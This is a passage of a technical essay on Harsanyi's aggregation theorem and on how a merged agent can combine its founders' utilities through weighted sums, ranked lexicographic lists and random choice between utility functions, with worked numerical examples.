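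Adding a fourth outcome *d* = (0.5, 0.5) to the running example illustrates the premise. If the merged agent maximises the expected value of the product u_A × u_B, it values *a* and *c* at 0 and *d* at 0.25. A and B are both indifferent between *d* and a fair coin toss between *a* and *c*, because each gets an expected utility of 0.5 either way. The merged agent prefers *d* to the toss, which it values at 0, so it violates Pareto indifference. No weighted sum of u_A and u_B can reproduce its preferences, because every weighted sum values *d* halfway between *a* and *c*.

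*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) gives a more intuitive argument than the algebra for why utilities should add up. Ann wants an apple, Bob wants a strawberry, and both like coconuts least. In one lottery, a fair coin decides whether both get the fruit they want or both get coconuts. In another, the coin decides which of them gets the wanted fruit while the other gets a coconut. Ann has an even chance of an apple in both lotteries, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry, so the merged agent must be indifferent. If two coconuts have value 0, half the value of pleasing both must equal half the value of pleasing Ann alone plus half the value of pleasing Bob alone, so the value of pleasing both is the sum of the values of pleasing each alone. The value of pleasing Ann alone is proportional to Ann's utility, because with Bob's fruit fixed the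 merged agent must rank lotteries as Ann does.

This argument assumes that any outcome for Ann can occur together with any outcome for Bob. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk report that Harsanyi's original proof relied on a similar assumption without stating it. Michael Resnik pointed this out in 1983, and Harsanyi made the assumption explicit in 1992. Hänni's proof doesn't need it, which matters for cases like the running example, where no outcome gives A and B their best results together.

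### The signs of the weights

With only the outcomes *a*, *b* and *c*, Pareto indifference imposes nothing at all, because no two different lotteries leave both A and B indifferent. The merged agent could have any utility function, including a perverse one that gives the compromise *b* a value of 0 and both *a* and *c* a value of 1. As the theorem predicts, this function is a weighted sum plus a constant:

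v = 3.5 − 2.5 × u_A − 2.5 × u_B.

This merged agent prefers a coin toss between *a* and *c* over *b*, although both members prefer *b*. Hänni points out that minus the sum of everyone's utilities always satisfies Pareto indifference.

Stronger Pareto conditions exclude such cases. Each row of the table below adds to the demands of the row above it.

| What the merged agent must do | Weights that represent it | A utility function it may still have |
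|---|---|---|
| Be indifferent whenever all members are | any sign | −u_A − u_B |
| Rank x at least as high as y whenever every member does | can all be nonnegative | u_A, which ignores B |
| Also prefer x to y if, in addition, some member prefers x | can all be positive | u_A + 0.001 × u_B |

Danan and colleagues note that the first two rows hold in both directions. For example, a merged agent with nonnegative weights always meets the second condition. *A note on affine aggregation* (De Meyer and Mongin, 1995) proves the results on signs in a general setting that allows infinitely many outcomes. The condition in the third row is called Strong Pareto. Harsanyi's 1955 theorem used only the indifference condition, though a footnote suggested the strong version.

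Hänni proves the claim in the second row with another separating plane. If v is not a constant plus a nonnegative combination of the members' utilities, some small shift of probabilities leaves no member worse off but lowers the merged agent's expected utility. For the perverse function above, moving equal amounts of probability from *a* and *c* to *b* is such a shift.

The third row is consistent with the previous section, where no positive weights led to the Pareto-optimal point (1, 0) of the quarter disc. There we asked only whether a single choice was Pareto-optimal, whereas Harsanyi's premises apply to the merged agent's preferences between all pairs of lotteries. An agent that satisfies Strong Pareto and picks (1, 0) from the quarter disc must violate one of the four axioms. For example, an agent that maximises A's utility and uses B's only to break ties violates continuity.

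### When the weights are unique

d’Aspremont and Mongin, in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi’s Aggregation Theorem*, describe a condition called Independent Prospects, which makes the weights unique. For each member there must be a pair of lotteries between which only that member is not indifferent. If p and q are such a pair for member i, all the other terms in the weighted sum cancel, leaving

w_i = (v(p) − v(q)) / (u_i(p) − u_i(q)).

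So we can calculate i's weight from the merged agent's utilities for the two lotteries. Doubling v doubles every weight, so only the ratios between weights matter. The formula also shows why Strong Pareto makes the weights positive in this case. If i prefers p and the other agents are indifferent between the two lotteries, the merged agent must prefer p too.

The running example meets the condition. B is indifferent between *b* and a lottery with a 30% chance of *a* and a 70% chance of *c*, whereas A gets 0.7 from *b* and 0.3 from the lottery. If the two percentages are swapped, only B has a preference between *b* and the lottery.

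Now let a third agent, C, join the merger, with a utility that is always the average of A's and B's. Any two lotteries that leave A and B indifferent also leave C indifferent, so no pair matters to C alone. Suppose the merged agent maximises u_A + u_B + u_C, which satisfies Strong Pareto. The following are all the same function:

u_A + u_B + u_C = 3 × u_C = 2 × u_A + 2 × u_B − u_C = 5 × u_C − u_A − u_B.

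We can't tell from the merged agent's choices alone whether it counts everyone equally, obeys only C, or opposes C. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, use a similar example to show that some weights may be negative even under Strong Pareto. The condition guarantees that a list of positive weights exists, but it doesn't rule out other lists that represent the same preferences.

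This matters in practice if C's preferences change, because the four formulas agree now but would then give different instructions. The theorem doesn't help here, since it covers only one fixed list of utility functions. Coulhon and Mongin (1989) stress that the theorem doesn't imply that the weights stay the same when the members' utilities change, even where the weights are unique.

### Small departures from unanimity

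A merged agent might respect unanimous preferences only approximately, for instance because it settles for options that are nearly as good as the best. Nascimento (2026), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, shows that Harsanyi's conclusion then holds approximately. Choose a number ε, and suppose that whenever every member finds x at least as good as y,

v(x) ≥ v(y) − ε.

With ε = 0, this is the condition in the second row of the table. With a positive ε, the merged agent may go against a unanimous ranking, as long as it prefers the other option by no more than ε on its own utility scale. Nascimento proves that the condition holds exactly when some weighted sum with nonnegative weights, plus a constant, is within ε/2 of v at every lottery.

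One direction is easy to prove. Suppose a weighted sum is always within ε/2 of v. If every member finds x at least as good as y, the sum for x is at least as high as the sum for y. Replacing each sum by v introduces an error of at most ε/2, so v(x) is at least v(y) − ε. The other direction is harder and, like the proof of the Arrow–Barankin–Blackwell theorem, relies on a minimax theorem, which gives weights for which the gap between v and the weighted sum varies by at most ε across lotteries. Choosing the constant so that the gap is centred on zero keeps the weighted sum within ε/2 of v.

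If the set of lotteries is compact and the utilities are continuous, as they are with finitely many outcomes, the distance from v to the nearest such sum is exactly half the largest violation. We can check this on the merged agent that values outcomes at u_A × u_B. Its largest violation is 0.25, the amount by which it prefers *d* to the coin toss between *a* and *c*. The function u_A + u_B − 0.875 comes within half of that:

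| Outcome | u_A × u_B | u_A + u_B − 0.875 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0 | 0.125 | −0.125 |
| *b* | 0.49 | 0.525 | −0.035 |
| *c* | 0 | 0.125 | −0.125 |
| *d* | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

An error of 0.125 is large for a function that ranges from 0 to 0.49, and the guarantee becomes worthless when ε is as large as the range of v. Nascimento illustrates this with two members who have exactly opposed preferences about one outcome and are indifferent between the two others. If the decision maker assigns 0 to the contested outcome and 0 and 1 to the two others, no weighted sum approximates these values better than a constant does. If it assigns 0.9 and 1 to the two others instead, a weighted sum comes within 0.05.

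The size of ε depends on the unit of the merged agent's utility, so a bound of 0.05 is informative only if we know the scale. Rescaling the members' utilities does not change ε, because their weights can be adjusted to compensate. Nascimento needs a stronger condition than an approximate version of Strong Pareto to guarantee strictly positive weights, and compares this difficulty to the problem of Pareto-optimal points that cannot be reached with positive weights.

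### Whether the sum measures welfare

Harsanyi presented the theorem as an argument for utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total welfare. The economist Amartya Sen accepted the mathematics but called the result "primarily a representation theorem". A von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function describes how someone chooses between lotteries, and Sen saw no reason why it should also measure how well that person's life goes.

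Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate the gap with a utility function that is the square root of well-being. If two people have five units of well-being each, their utilities add up to 2 × √5, or about 4.47. If one has ten units and the other none, the sum is √10, or about 3.16. A merged agent that adds these utilities prefers the equal outcome, although total well-being is the same in both. This agent satisfies all of Harsanyi's premises, but it is prioritarian rather than utilitarian, meaning that it gives more weight to gains for people who are badly off.

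John Weymark, who surveyed the debate in 1991, added that the linear form itself depends on a convention. Suppose we replace A's expected utility for each lottery with its square. Since A's utilities lie between 0 and 1, the lotteries A prefers still get higher numbers. A merged agent that maximised u_A + u_B behaves as before, but it now maximises the square root of A's new number plus u_B, which is not a weighted sum of the new number and u_B.

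Neither objection undermines the theorem as a guide to designing a merged agent. An expected-utility maximiser that respects the founders' unanimous preferences will behave as if it maximised a weighted sum of their utilities, whatever those utilities measure. The objections matter when someone argues that the outcome is best for the group because the sum is highest.

Sen also complained that the weights depend on the particular utility functions in the sum, whereas a utilitarian decides how much people count before learning what they want. Mongin answers this with a more general theorem about a rule that assigns a group ranking of lotteries to every possible list of utility functions, rather than to one fixed list. Suppose the ranking of two lotteries depends only on the members' utilities for those two, and the rule satisfies Pareto indifference and the expected-utility axioms. If the set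 of lotteries is rich enough (three outcomes suffice), the same weights then apply whatever the members' utility functions are, and these weights are unique up to scale. If the rule also ignores the members' names, the weights are equal.

The rule achieves this by using the utility numbers as given. Doubling all of A's numbers doubles A's influence without changing A's preferences. A later section discusses how to choose the units. Mongin also leaves open whether the numbers measure the strength of anyone's preferences, and calls this "perhaps the most vexing" of the remaining questions.

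Fleurbaey and Mongin address that question by introducing a classical utilitarian who already has a measure of each person's welfare and ranks riskless outcomes by total welfare. This measure agrees with each person's own ranking of riskless outcomes, but it need not be a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function. They then assume that the utilitarian can extend the ranking to lotteries while satisfying the expected-utility axioms and Pareto indifference. By Harsanyi's theorem, the extended ranking must also follow a weighted sum of the individuals' von Neumann–Morgenstern utility functions.

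The two sums must therefore rank certain outcomes in the same way, which is a severe restriction. On a graph with two people's welfare on the axes, outcomes with the same total welfare lie on a straight line, but if utility is the square root of welfare, outcomes with the same weighted sum of utilities lie on a curve. Fleurbaey and Mongin prove that, when the possible outcomes are varied enough, the sums can agree only if each person's utility is a linear function of their welfare. Any merged agent that satisfies Harsanyi's premises then maximises a weighted sum of welfare, though the weights may be unequal.

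This is a good answer to the charge that the theorem has nothing to do with utilitarianism, but it doesn't show that utility is linear in welfare. Someone who thinks people are right to be cautious with their own welfare can instead conclude that a classical utilitarian can't satisfy both the axioms and Pareto indifference when choosing between lotteries. Fleurbaey and Mongin accept that a critic may reject those conditions, but argue that such a critic disputes the theorem's premises, not its relevance to utilitarianism.

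Gustafsson and Kowalczyk describe a different response, due to Broome and the philosopher Hilary Greaves. We may know that one life is better than another without having a definite measure of how much better. If so, we can use expected utility to define amounts of welfare, and utility is then linear in welfare by definition. This response is weaker if other measures have as good a claim, such as how many years in a mediocre state are as good as one year in a good state.

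### Food and water

A commenter on *A fungibility theorem* raised a separate objection, about one person who has several values. A survivor needs both food and water, and lives for about as many days as the scarcer of the two allows. The survivor can have either 1,000 units of one resource or 100 units of each. If the weights on food and water add up to 1, the balanced package scores 100, while 1,000 units of the more heavily weighted resource score at least 500. A survivor who maximises the weighted sum takes the 1,000 units and dies after about a day, instead of living for more than 100.

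Changing the weights doesn't help, because the balanced package is not Pareto-optimal. A coin toss between 1,000 units of food and 1,000 units of water gives an expected 500 units of each. The survivor also violates Pareto indifference, because a certain 500 units of each has the same expected amounts as this coin toss but provides about 500 days of life instead of about one.

Other commenters replied that the survivor ultimately values survival, not food and water. If the value to maximise is days of life, the balanced package is clearly better. One reply connected this to the post's condition that each item on the list must be something whose expected amount the person wants to maximise when nothing else is at stake. Food doesn't meet this condition, because someone with three units of water and no food would rather have three units of food for certain than an even chance of seven, although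 the gamble has the higher expected amount.

The critic then suggested a case in which days of life equal food multiplied by water. If the amount of water is known, the survivor wants as much expected food as possible. But if the amount of water is also uncertain, it matters whether food and water arrive together, and expected amounts don't capture this. The critic accepted that the theorem does not apply here either, and asked whether it applies to the things people usually list as separate values, such as their own happiness and everyone's average happiness. Another participant in the thread was fairly sure that it does not.

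A merger of separate agents is less prone to this problem. If A needs both food and water, A's utility function already gives a low value to outcomes with only one of them. The merged agent adds A's overall utility to B's, rather than adding separate values for A's food and water.

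## Lexicographic orderings of weighted sums

A weighted sum cannot always single out the outcome the founders want, even when that outcome is a corner, such as (1, 1) in the two-good economy. The second step of cousin_it's proposal therefore gives the merged agent a ranked list of weighted sums.

The merged agent works through the list in rounds. In round 1 it keeps the feasible points that maximise the first sum and discards the rest. In round 2 it keeps those survivors that maximise the second sum, and so on to the end of the list. If U is the feasible utility set and w_t1, …, w_tn are the weights in round t, then U_0 = U and

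U_t = the points of U_(t−1) with the highest value of w_t1 × u1 + … + w_tn × un.

The merged agent may choose any point that remains after the last round. If U is compact, at least one point remains, because the points that maximize a weighted sum over a nonempty compact set form another nonempty compact set. The procedure is called lexicographic because it works like dictionary order, in which the second letter matters only if the first letters agree.

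### A corner that no weighted sum singles out

Suppose A and B divide one unit of money, and each agent's utility equals the amount it receives. A can receive up to half a unit at no cost, but transfers above that lose 4 × (u_A − 0.5)² on the way. The Pareto frontier is then

u_B = 1 − u_A, if u_A is at most 0.5;
u_B = 1 − u_A − 4 × (u_A − 0.5)², if u_A is between 0.5 and 0.75.

At u_A = 0.75, B gets nothing. The agents can also throw money away, so every point with nonnegative utilities below the frontier is feasible. The frontier consists of a straight part and an arc that meet at J = (0.5, 0.5). The loss initially grows slowly enough that both parts have slope −1 at J, so the frontier has no kink there.

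Let B's weight be 1 and A's weight be w. If w is between 1 and 3, the weighted sum reaches its maximum on the arc at u_A = 0.5 + (w − 1)/8.

| Weight on A | What maximises the sum |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | (0, 1) |
| 1 | every point on the segment from (0, 1) to J |
| 1.008 | about (0.501, 0.499) |
| 1.08 | (0.51, 0.4896) |
| 2 | (0.625, 0.3125) |

J maximizes a weighted sum only when the weights are equal, and then every other point on the segment does too. No weighted sum has J as its only maximum, so J is not an exposed point. But J is a corner. If it were the midpoint of two other feasible points, the total utilities of those two points would average 1. No feasible point has a total above 1, so both points would lie on the segment. This is impossible because J is an endpoint of the segment and so cannot be the midpoint of two other points on it.

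A list of two sums does single out J. Maximising u_A + u_B narrows the options to the segment, and then maximising u_A over the segment leaves only J. cousin_it gave this list as an example.

### Is the second step necessary?

In the comments on abramdemski's post, jessicata did not see why the proposal needed ranked lists. jessicata wrote that every point on the Pareto frontier is a mixture of pointy points, just as any point on a face of a polyhedron is a mixture of that face's corners. If so, weighted sums and random choice between them would be enough. cousin_it replied that the second step was for frontiers that change smoothly from flat to curved, where no pointy point lies exactly on the edge of the flat part, but added that this probably doesn't matter "if things are finite enough". jessicata agreed.

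Each of them was right about a different kind of set. With finitely many outcomes, the feasible set is a polygon or its higher-dimensional counterpart. The *Supplement to “‘Near’ weighted utilitarian characterizations of Pareto optima”* (Che, Kim and colleagues, 2024) uses the fact that every face of such a set is exposed, and that this remains true after we add all the points the agents could reach by throwing utility away. Each Pareto-optimal corner is therefore the only point that maximizes some weighted sum with positive weights. The supplement extends this to problems with infinitely many options where linear constraints define the options and each agent's utility is the lowest of finitely many linear functions.

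On the curved frontier, jessicata's shortcut of choosing randomly between exposed points can't produce J, because J is a corner and a corner is not a mixture of other points. Random choice can come close to J, but a single weighted sum can come just as close. For example, a weight of 1.008 on A already gives (0.501, 0.499). With the second step, the founders get exactly the outcome they agreed on, whereas weighted sums alone would only get them as close to it as they like.

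cousin_it also said that lists reach only some of the points on the edges of flat parts. With two agents they reach all of them, because a flat part is a segment and its edge consists of two endpoints, both of them corners. With three agents a flat part can be a polygon. Its edge then contains straight segments, and no list singles out a point in the middle of one.

### Pareto optimality in at most n rounds

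Che and colleagues prove that ranked lists describe Pareto optimality exactly, which neither positive nor nonnegative weights do on their own. Say that an agent counts in a round if its weight in that round is above zero. For n agents and a closed convex feasible set, a point is Pareto-optimal if and only if it survives some list of at most n rounds in which

- no weight is negative,
- every agent who counts in one round also counts in the next, and
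- the list ends with the first round in which all agents count.

In the two-good economy, a first round with weights (1, 0) leaves every outcome in which A gets all of the first good. A second round with weights (1, 1) then selects the outcome (1, 1), because the remaining outcomes differ only in B's utility.

Every survivor is Pareto-optimal. Suppose instead that p survives every round, but some feasible point v is better than p for one agent and worse for none. Then v scores at least as high as p in every round, so v also reaches the last round. Every weight is positive in that round, so v scores strictly higher than p and p does not survive, which is a contradiction.

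The other direction starts with a Pareto-optimal point p and constructs a list that p survives. The proof uses faces. A face of a convex set is a convex subset that, whenever it contains a point strictly between two points of the set, also contains those two points. Each corner of a polyhedron is a single-point face, and its flat parts are larger faces. Every point of the set has a smallest face containing it, and F denotes the one for p.

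1. *All of F is Pareto-optimal.* Suppose some q in F were worse than a feasible point v for one agent and better for none. Since F is the smallest face containing p, p is not on its edge, and the line from q to p continues a little way past p inside F, to a point r. So p is a mixture of q and r. Replacing q by v in this mixture gives a feasible point that is better than p for some agent and worse for none, which is impossible.
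2. *Add the wasteful points.* Enlarge the feasible set by every point that the agents could reach by throwing utility away. This adds no Pareto-optimal points and removes none, and F is still a face. A weighted sum with a negative weight now has no maximum, because throwing away that agent's utility raises the sum without limit.
3. *Narrow the set down to F.* Some weighted sum has a maximum at p without being constant on the whole set. Its maxima form a smaller face that contains F. If this face is larger than F, treat it as the new set and repeat. Each round lowers the dimension by at least one, so after at most n rounds only F is left.
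4. *Repair negative weights.* From the second round on, the sums found in step 3 may have negative weights. To remove them, add a large multiple of the previous round's weights. All the survivors have the same score under those weights, so the addition doesn't change their ranking. It makes the weight of every agent who already counted positive. An agent who has not yet counted can't have a negative weight, because the surviving set still allows it to throw utility away.
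5. *Check that everyone counts.* If B never had a positive weight, the final face F would still contain points where B throws utility away. These are not Pareto-optimal, which contradicts step 1.

Finally, Che and colleagues check that the same weights work on the original feasible set. The wasteful points were needed only to control the signs of the weights, and F survives every round without them. We can then end the list at the first round in which every agent has positive weight, because a point that survives the full list also survives the shortened one.

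For J, the first round has weights (1, 1) and leaves the segment from (0, 1) to J. Maximising u_A − u_B would then select J, but B's weight is negative. Adding twice the first round's weights to (1, −1) gives (3, 1). Since u_A + u_B = 1 everywhere on the segment, 3 × u_A + u_B equals u_A − u_B + 2 there, so it is also maximised at J.

Step 3 is a known result in geometry, but the faces it produces have different names in different papers. Gorokhovik (2025), in *Characterizations of Faces of Convex Sets in Infinite-dimensional Vector Spaces*, calls them "lexicographically exposed" and credits Juan Enrique Martínez-Legaz with proving in 1997 that in finitely many dimensions every face is of this kind. Che and colleagues call them "eventually exposed", and *Cycle Matroids of Graphings* (2024) calls the corners among them "weakly exposed". Scott (2026), in *Convexity from order*, derives the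 result from a more general one about rankings of points that stay the same when the same vector is added to both points or both are multiplied by the same positive number. For any such ranking, the points that rank at least as low as all the others, if there are any, form a face, and every nonempty face arises in this way. Gorokhovik's and Scott's theorems also cover infinitely many dimensions. Che and colleagues regard extending their own theorem to infinitely many agents as an open problem, because their proof needs the number of dimensions to be finite in order to end.

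### Allowing and singling out

The theorem is about which points a list *allows*. A one-round list with weights (1, 1) allows J and the rest of the segment, and the theorem's lists stop there because both agents already count. To *single out* J, the merged agent must continue breaking ties in further rounds. If we permit these extra rounds, lists single out exactly the Pareto-optimal corners.

First, a point that a list singles out is always a corner. Suppose p is the midpoint of two different feasible points q and r. In round 1, the score of p is the average of the scores of q and r. If p has the highest score, neither q nor r can score lower, because the other would then have to score higher than p. So both survive, and the same argument applies in every later round. Whenever p survives the list, q and r do too. Engineers have proved a similar result for controllers that minimise violations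 of their constraints in order of priority and consider running costs last. *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC* shows that the point such a controller reaches is a corner of the set of attainable values, enlarged by all worse values. <br>

That 2026 paper assumes that the controller's options form a compact set, which the midpoint argument does not need.

Conversely, every Pareto-optimal corner p has a list that selects only p. The smallest face containing p is p itself, so the rounds in step 3 narrow the set down to p. The list therefore has at most n rounds, all with nonnegative weights, and by step 5 every agent has a positive weight in at least one of them.

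For any other Pareto-optimal point, the smallest face F containing it has more than one point, and every list that allows the point allows all of F. In the money example, a list that allows (0.25, 0.75) also allows (0, 1) and J. In the running example, a list that allows the coin toss between *a* and *b* also allows *a* and *b* themselves. Founders who want such a point need a different kind of rule, such as a random choice between lists.

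### Infinitesimal weights

We can replace a ranked list by one weighted sum if we allow hyperreal weights. These can include a positive number ε that is smaller than every positive real number, and the usual rules of arithmetic still apply. To combine a list, multiply the second round's weights by ε, the third round's by ε², and so on, and add them all up. The list "maximise u_A + u_B, break ties by u_A" becomes

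(1 + ε) × u_A + u_B.

J scores 1 + 0.5ε and (0, 1) scores 1, so J is ahead by an infinitely small margin. The point (0.51, 0.4896) gives A slightly more than J does, but it scores only 0.9996 + 0.51ε. Compared with J, it gains 0.01ε in the second term and loses 0.0004 in the first, and 0.0004 is larger than any real multiple of ε. In general, a difference in an earlier round is a positive real number, so later rounds can never outweigh it. If we replace ε with a real number such as 0.008, the maximum moves from J to a point further along the arc.

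Che and colleagues prove that a point of a closed convex set is Pareto-optimal exactly when it maximises a sum whose weights are obtained in this way from one of the lists in their theorem. In *Characterizing Pareto Optimality Using Hyperreal Numbers*, Barbanel and Taylor (2009) had already used hyperreal numbers to replace a multi-round procedure in fair division theory.

Arbitrary positive hyperreal weights also characterise Pareto optimality. Che and colleagues restrict the weights further because they want rules that resemble ordinary weighted sums as closely as possible, and they use axioms to make the resemblance precise.

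### Continuity

Suppose a merged agent ranks all possible lists of utilities, completely and transitively. Che and colleagues start from three axioms:

- *Pareto Principle*: if x is better than y for one agent and worse for none, the merged agent prefers x.
- *Invariance*: the ranking of x and y stays the same if we add a constant to each agent's utility (possibly a different one for each agent), or multiply everyone's utilities by the same positive number.
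- *Continuity*: if the merged agent prefers x to y, it still does after any small enough change in the utilities in x.

The rankings that satisfy all three axioms are exactly the weighted sums with positive real weights, by a 2002 theorem of Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers. Lists with more than one round violate Continuity. For example, with weights (1, ε), the merged agent prefers (1, 1) to (1, 0), because A is indifferent and B gains. But if A's utility in the first option falls by any real amount, even to 0.999, the merged agent prefers (1, 0), no matter how much B loses.

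The ranking does tolerate small changes in B's utility. For example, the merged agent prefers (1, 0.9) to (1, 0). This suggests a weaker axiom, *Weak Continuity*: whenever the merged agent prefers x to y, at least one agent's utility in x can change slightly without reversing the preference. Che and colleagues show that the Pareto Principle, Invariance and Weak Continuity together characterise the rankings given by their lists. In these rankings, as with ordinary weighted sums, an agent's weight does not depend on how well off it is.

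cousin_it's example list fails even the weaker axiom. It ranks (0.6, 0.4) above (0.4, 0.6), because the totals are equal and A prefers the first. If either agent's utility in the first option falls by 0.001, the total drops below 1 and the preference reverses. Che and colleagues consider rankings of this kind superfluous, because any Pareto-optimal point that maximises (1 + ε) × u_A + u_B also maximises u_A + u_B. That is true if the aim is to allow every Pareto-optimal point. But founders who want to guarantee J need the extra tie-break, and no list that satisfies Weak Continuity will do. With two agents, such a list either has one round, which can't single out J, or begins by maximising one agent's utility alone, which eliminates J.

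The failure of continuity matters in practice because nobody measures utilities exactly. Suppose the founders overestimate B's utilities by a tenth of a percent. The first round then maximises u_A + 1.001 × u_B, whose only maximum is at (0, 1), so the merged agent gives B everything instead of half. With a weight of 1.08 on A and no tie-break, the same error changes A's share of 0.51 by little more than 0.0001. Founders who can accept (0.51, 0.4896) instead of J are safer with the ordinary weighted sum.

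Infinitely unequal weights are also hard to defend as a way to treat people, since an agent who counts only in the second round never gets anything that would make the first-round agents even slightly worse off. *Lexitarian Population Ethics* (Rusonik, Samuelson and Gilboa, 2026) also uses ranked sums, but its social planner ranks needs instead of people. The planner might first maximise everyone's total health and nutrition, and use total self-fulfilment only to break ties. The planner can then reduce some people's nutrition to provide medicine for others, but not to provide art classes.

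This avoids ranking people, but it can conflict with Pareto optimality as we defined it. If every founder would give up a little food for a lot of art, a merged agent with this ranking refuses a trade they all want. Rusonik and colleagues accept that their planner may depart from individual preferences, because it evaluates everyone's situation with its own utility functions.

### Serial dictatorship

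In the simplest ranked lists, one agent decides each round. In a serial dictatorship, the first agent keeps the outcomes it likes best, the second agent keeps its favourites among those, and so on. Che and colleagues describe their procedure as a generalisation of serial dictatorship. Institutions use serial dictatorship, often with agents in random order, to allocate things that people can't divide or buy from each other, such as school places, public housing and donor organs.

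A serial dictatorship always yields a Pareto-optimal result, but it can reach only a few of them. In the money example, A would choose (0.75, 0) and B would choose (0, 1). In the running example, the two orders give *a* and *c*, but not the compromise *b*. Reaching compromises requires rounds in which several agents are considered together. At Columbia University, for example, groups of students take turns choosing a suite, and the members of each group presumably then negotiate over the rooms in it. Joint rounds also create a problem, because agents may misreport their utilities if the merged agent has to ask for them. Che and colleagues leave this problem aside.

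One might hope to divide the agents into separate groups, with each group in charge of one round. This works for two agents but not always for three. Let A, B and C have utilities with u_A ≥ 0, u_B ≥ 0, u_C ≥ −1 and

u_A + u_B + s² ≤ 1,

where s is the amount by which u_A + u_C exceeds zero (and s = 0 if it doesn't). This set is convex and compact. When u_A + u_B = 1, s must be zero, so C's utility is at most −u_A, and each unit that A gains costs C a unit.

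The point (1/2, 1/2, −1/2) is Pareto-optimal. The utilities of A and B can't add up to more than 1, so neither can gain unless the other loses. When both have 1/2, C can't have more than −1/2.

In the first round, A and B must have equal weights and C must have weight zero. If C had a positive weight, raising u_C by a small amount s would increase the weighted sum in proportion to s, while A and B would lose only s² between them. For s = 0.01, C gains 0.01 and the others lose 0.0001. Similarly, if the weights of A and B differed, a small transfer between them would raise the sum.

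The survivors of the first round are the points where u_A + u_B = 1 and u_C is at most −u_A. If C were in charge of the second round, C would choose (0, 1, 0), where A gets nothing. To keep (1/2, 1/2, −1/2), the second round needs weights a, b and c for which no other division between A and B scores higher. Along the best survivors for C, where u_C = −u_A, the weighted sum is

a × u_A + b × (1 − u_A) − c × u_A = b + (a − b − c) × u_A.

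The point with u_A = 1/2 is a maximum only if a = b + c. C must have a positive weight by the last round, so A must have one too, even though A already counted in the first round. The weights (2, 1, 1) work, and all points on the segment from (0, 1, 0) to (1, 0, −1) tie under them.

A variation on this example shows that some rounds may add no new agent. Let u_C be at least 0, and let s be the amount by which u_A + u_C² exceeds u_B. The point (1/2, 1/2, 0) is Pareto-optimal, and the first round must again have weights proportional to (1, 1, 0). Among the points that survive this round, u_C can be at most √(u_B − u_A). Moving 0.0002 from A to B therefore gives C 0.02, which is a hundred times as much, and smaller transfers have even higher ratios. Any positive weight on C in the second round would therefore eliminate (1/2, 1/2, 0). The second round must give positive weight only to A and B,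 for example with weights (2, 1, 0), and C can be added only in the third. Che and colleagues say that the set of agents with positive weight grows in every round, which is slightly too strong for cases like this one. The construction in their proof requires only that no agent drops out.

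## Choosing at random between utility functions

Ranked lists cannot pick out a point inside a flat part, such as the coin toss between *a* and *b*. In the third step of cousin_it's proposal, the founders reach such points by choosing the merged agent's utility function at random before it starts work. For example, they toss a fair coin and build an agent that maximises 0.8 × u_A + 0.2 × u_B on heads, or 0.5 × u_A + 0.5 × u_B on tails. The heads agent chooses *a* and the tails agent chooses *b*. Neither agent randomises, but before the toss the founders' expected utilities are (0.85, 0.35).

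### At most n corners

The general claim is that if the feasible utility set U is closed, bounded and convex, every Pareto-optimal point p is a mixture of at most n Pareto-optimal corners, where n is the number of agents. These corners all lie on the smallest face of U containing p. The proof finds them one at a time.

1. Let F be the smallest face of U that contains p. As the previous section showed, every point of F is Pareto-optimal.
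2. F has at most n − 1 dimensions. If it had n, it would contain a small ball around one of its points, and some other point of that ball would be better for everyone.
3. If F is a single point, p is a corner and the search is over. Otherwise, pick any corner q of F and follow the straight line from q through p until it leaves F. Call the last point r. Then p is a mixture of q and r.
4. The point r lies on the edge of F, so it belongs to a smaller face with at least one dimension fewer. Repeat step 3 with r and that face. Each repetition uses up one corner and at least one dimension, so the search ends with at most n corners.

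Each corner of F is also a corner of U, because a face contains both ends of any feasible segment that passes through it. Each corner of F therefore has a ranked list that selects only that corner. If the founders choose one of these lists at random with the right probabilities, the agents' expected utilities equal those of p.

To reach some points on the frontier, a draw must include all n corners. If three agents divide one unit of a good and each agent's utility equals its share, the frontier is a triangle with corners (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). A draw among these corners must include all three to give each agent an expected utility of 1/3.

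The money example from the previous section shows why the draw may need ranked lists. The point (0.25, 0.75) is halfway between (0, 1) and J = (0.5, 0.5). The founders can reach it with a fair coin that decides whether the merged agent, after maximising u_A + u_B, breaks ties in favour of A or of B. If they replace the list for J with a single sum that puts a weight of 1.008 on A, that sum selects (0.501, 0.498996), and the draw gives (0.2505, 0.749498). The flat part of the frontier contains (0.2505, 0.7495), which is two millionths of a unit better for B and equally good for A.

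### The drawn functions must favour the same flat part

cousin_it's comment does not restrict which lists may enter the draw, and some draws are wasteful. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the merged agent maximises u_A or u_B. It then chooses *a* or *c*, and each founder expects 0.5 instead of the 0.7 that *b* would give them both. Either merged agent makes a Pareto-optimal choice, but the process that creates it does not.

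A draw is Pareto-optimal if and only if all the points it might select lie on a single face whose points are all Pareto-optimal. If there is such a face, it also contains their mixture, because faces are convex, so the mixture is Pareto-optimal. Conversely, if the mixture is Pareto-optimal, so is every point on the smallest face containing it, and that face contains all the points in the mixture by the definition of a face.

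With finitely many outcomes, we can check this condition by looking for one set of positive weights under which all the selected points tie for the maximum. In the running example, *a* and *b* tie when A's weight is 0.7, and *b* and *c* tie when it is 0.3, but no weight makes *a* and *c* tie for the maximum. The functions in the draw can use other weights, as 0.8 and 0.5 did above, as long as the points they select tie for the maximum under some common weights. With infinitely many options, we look instead for a common ranked list of the kind Che and colleagues describe.

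Whether a draw among given points is Pareto-optimal does not depend on the odds, as long as each point has some chance of being chosen. On a frontier that curves everywhere, such as that of the quarter disc, no two points share a flat part, so no draw between different points is Pareto-optimal. For example, an even draw between (1, 0) and (0, 1) on the quarter disc gives each agent an expected utility of 0.5, although both could have about 0.707. Founders with such a frontier should choose one weighted sum instead of drawing at random.

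### Random dictatorship

The wasteful draw between u_A and u_B is an example of random dictatorship, in which the group picks one agent at random and adopts that agent's favourite outcome. When agents may be indifferent between outcomes, the group can use random serial dictatorship, which is serial dictatorship with the agents in random order.

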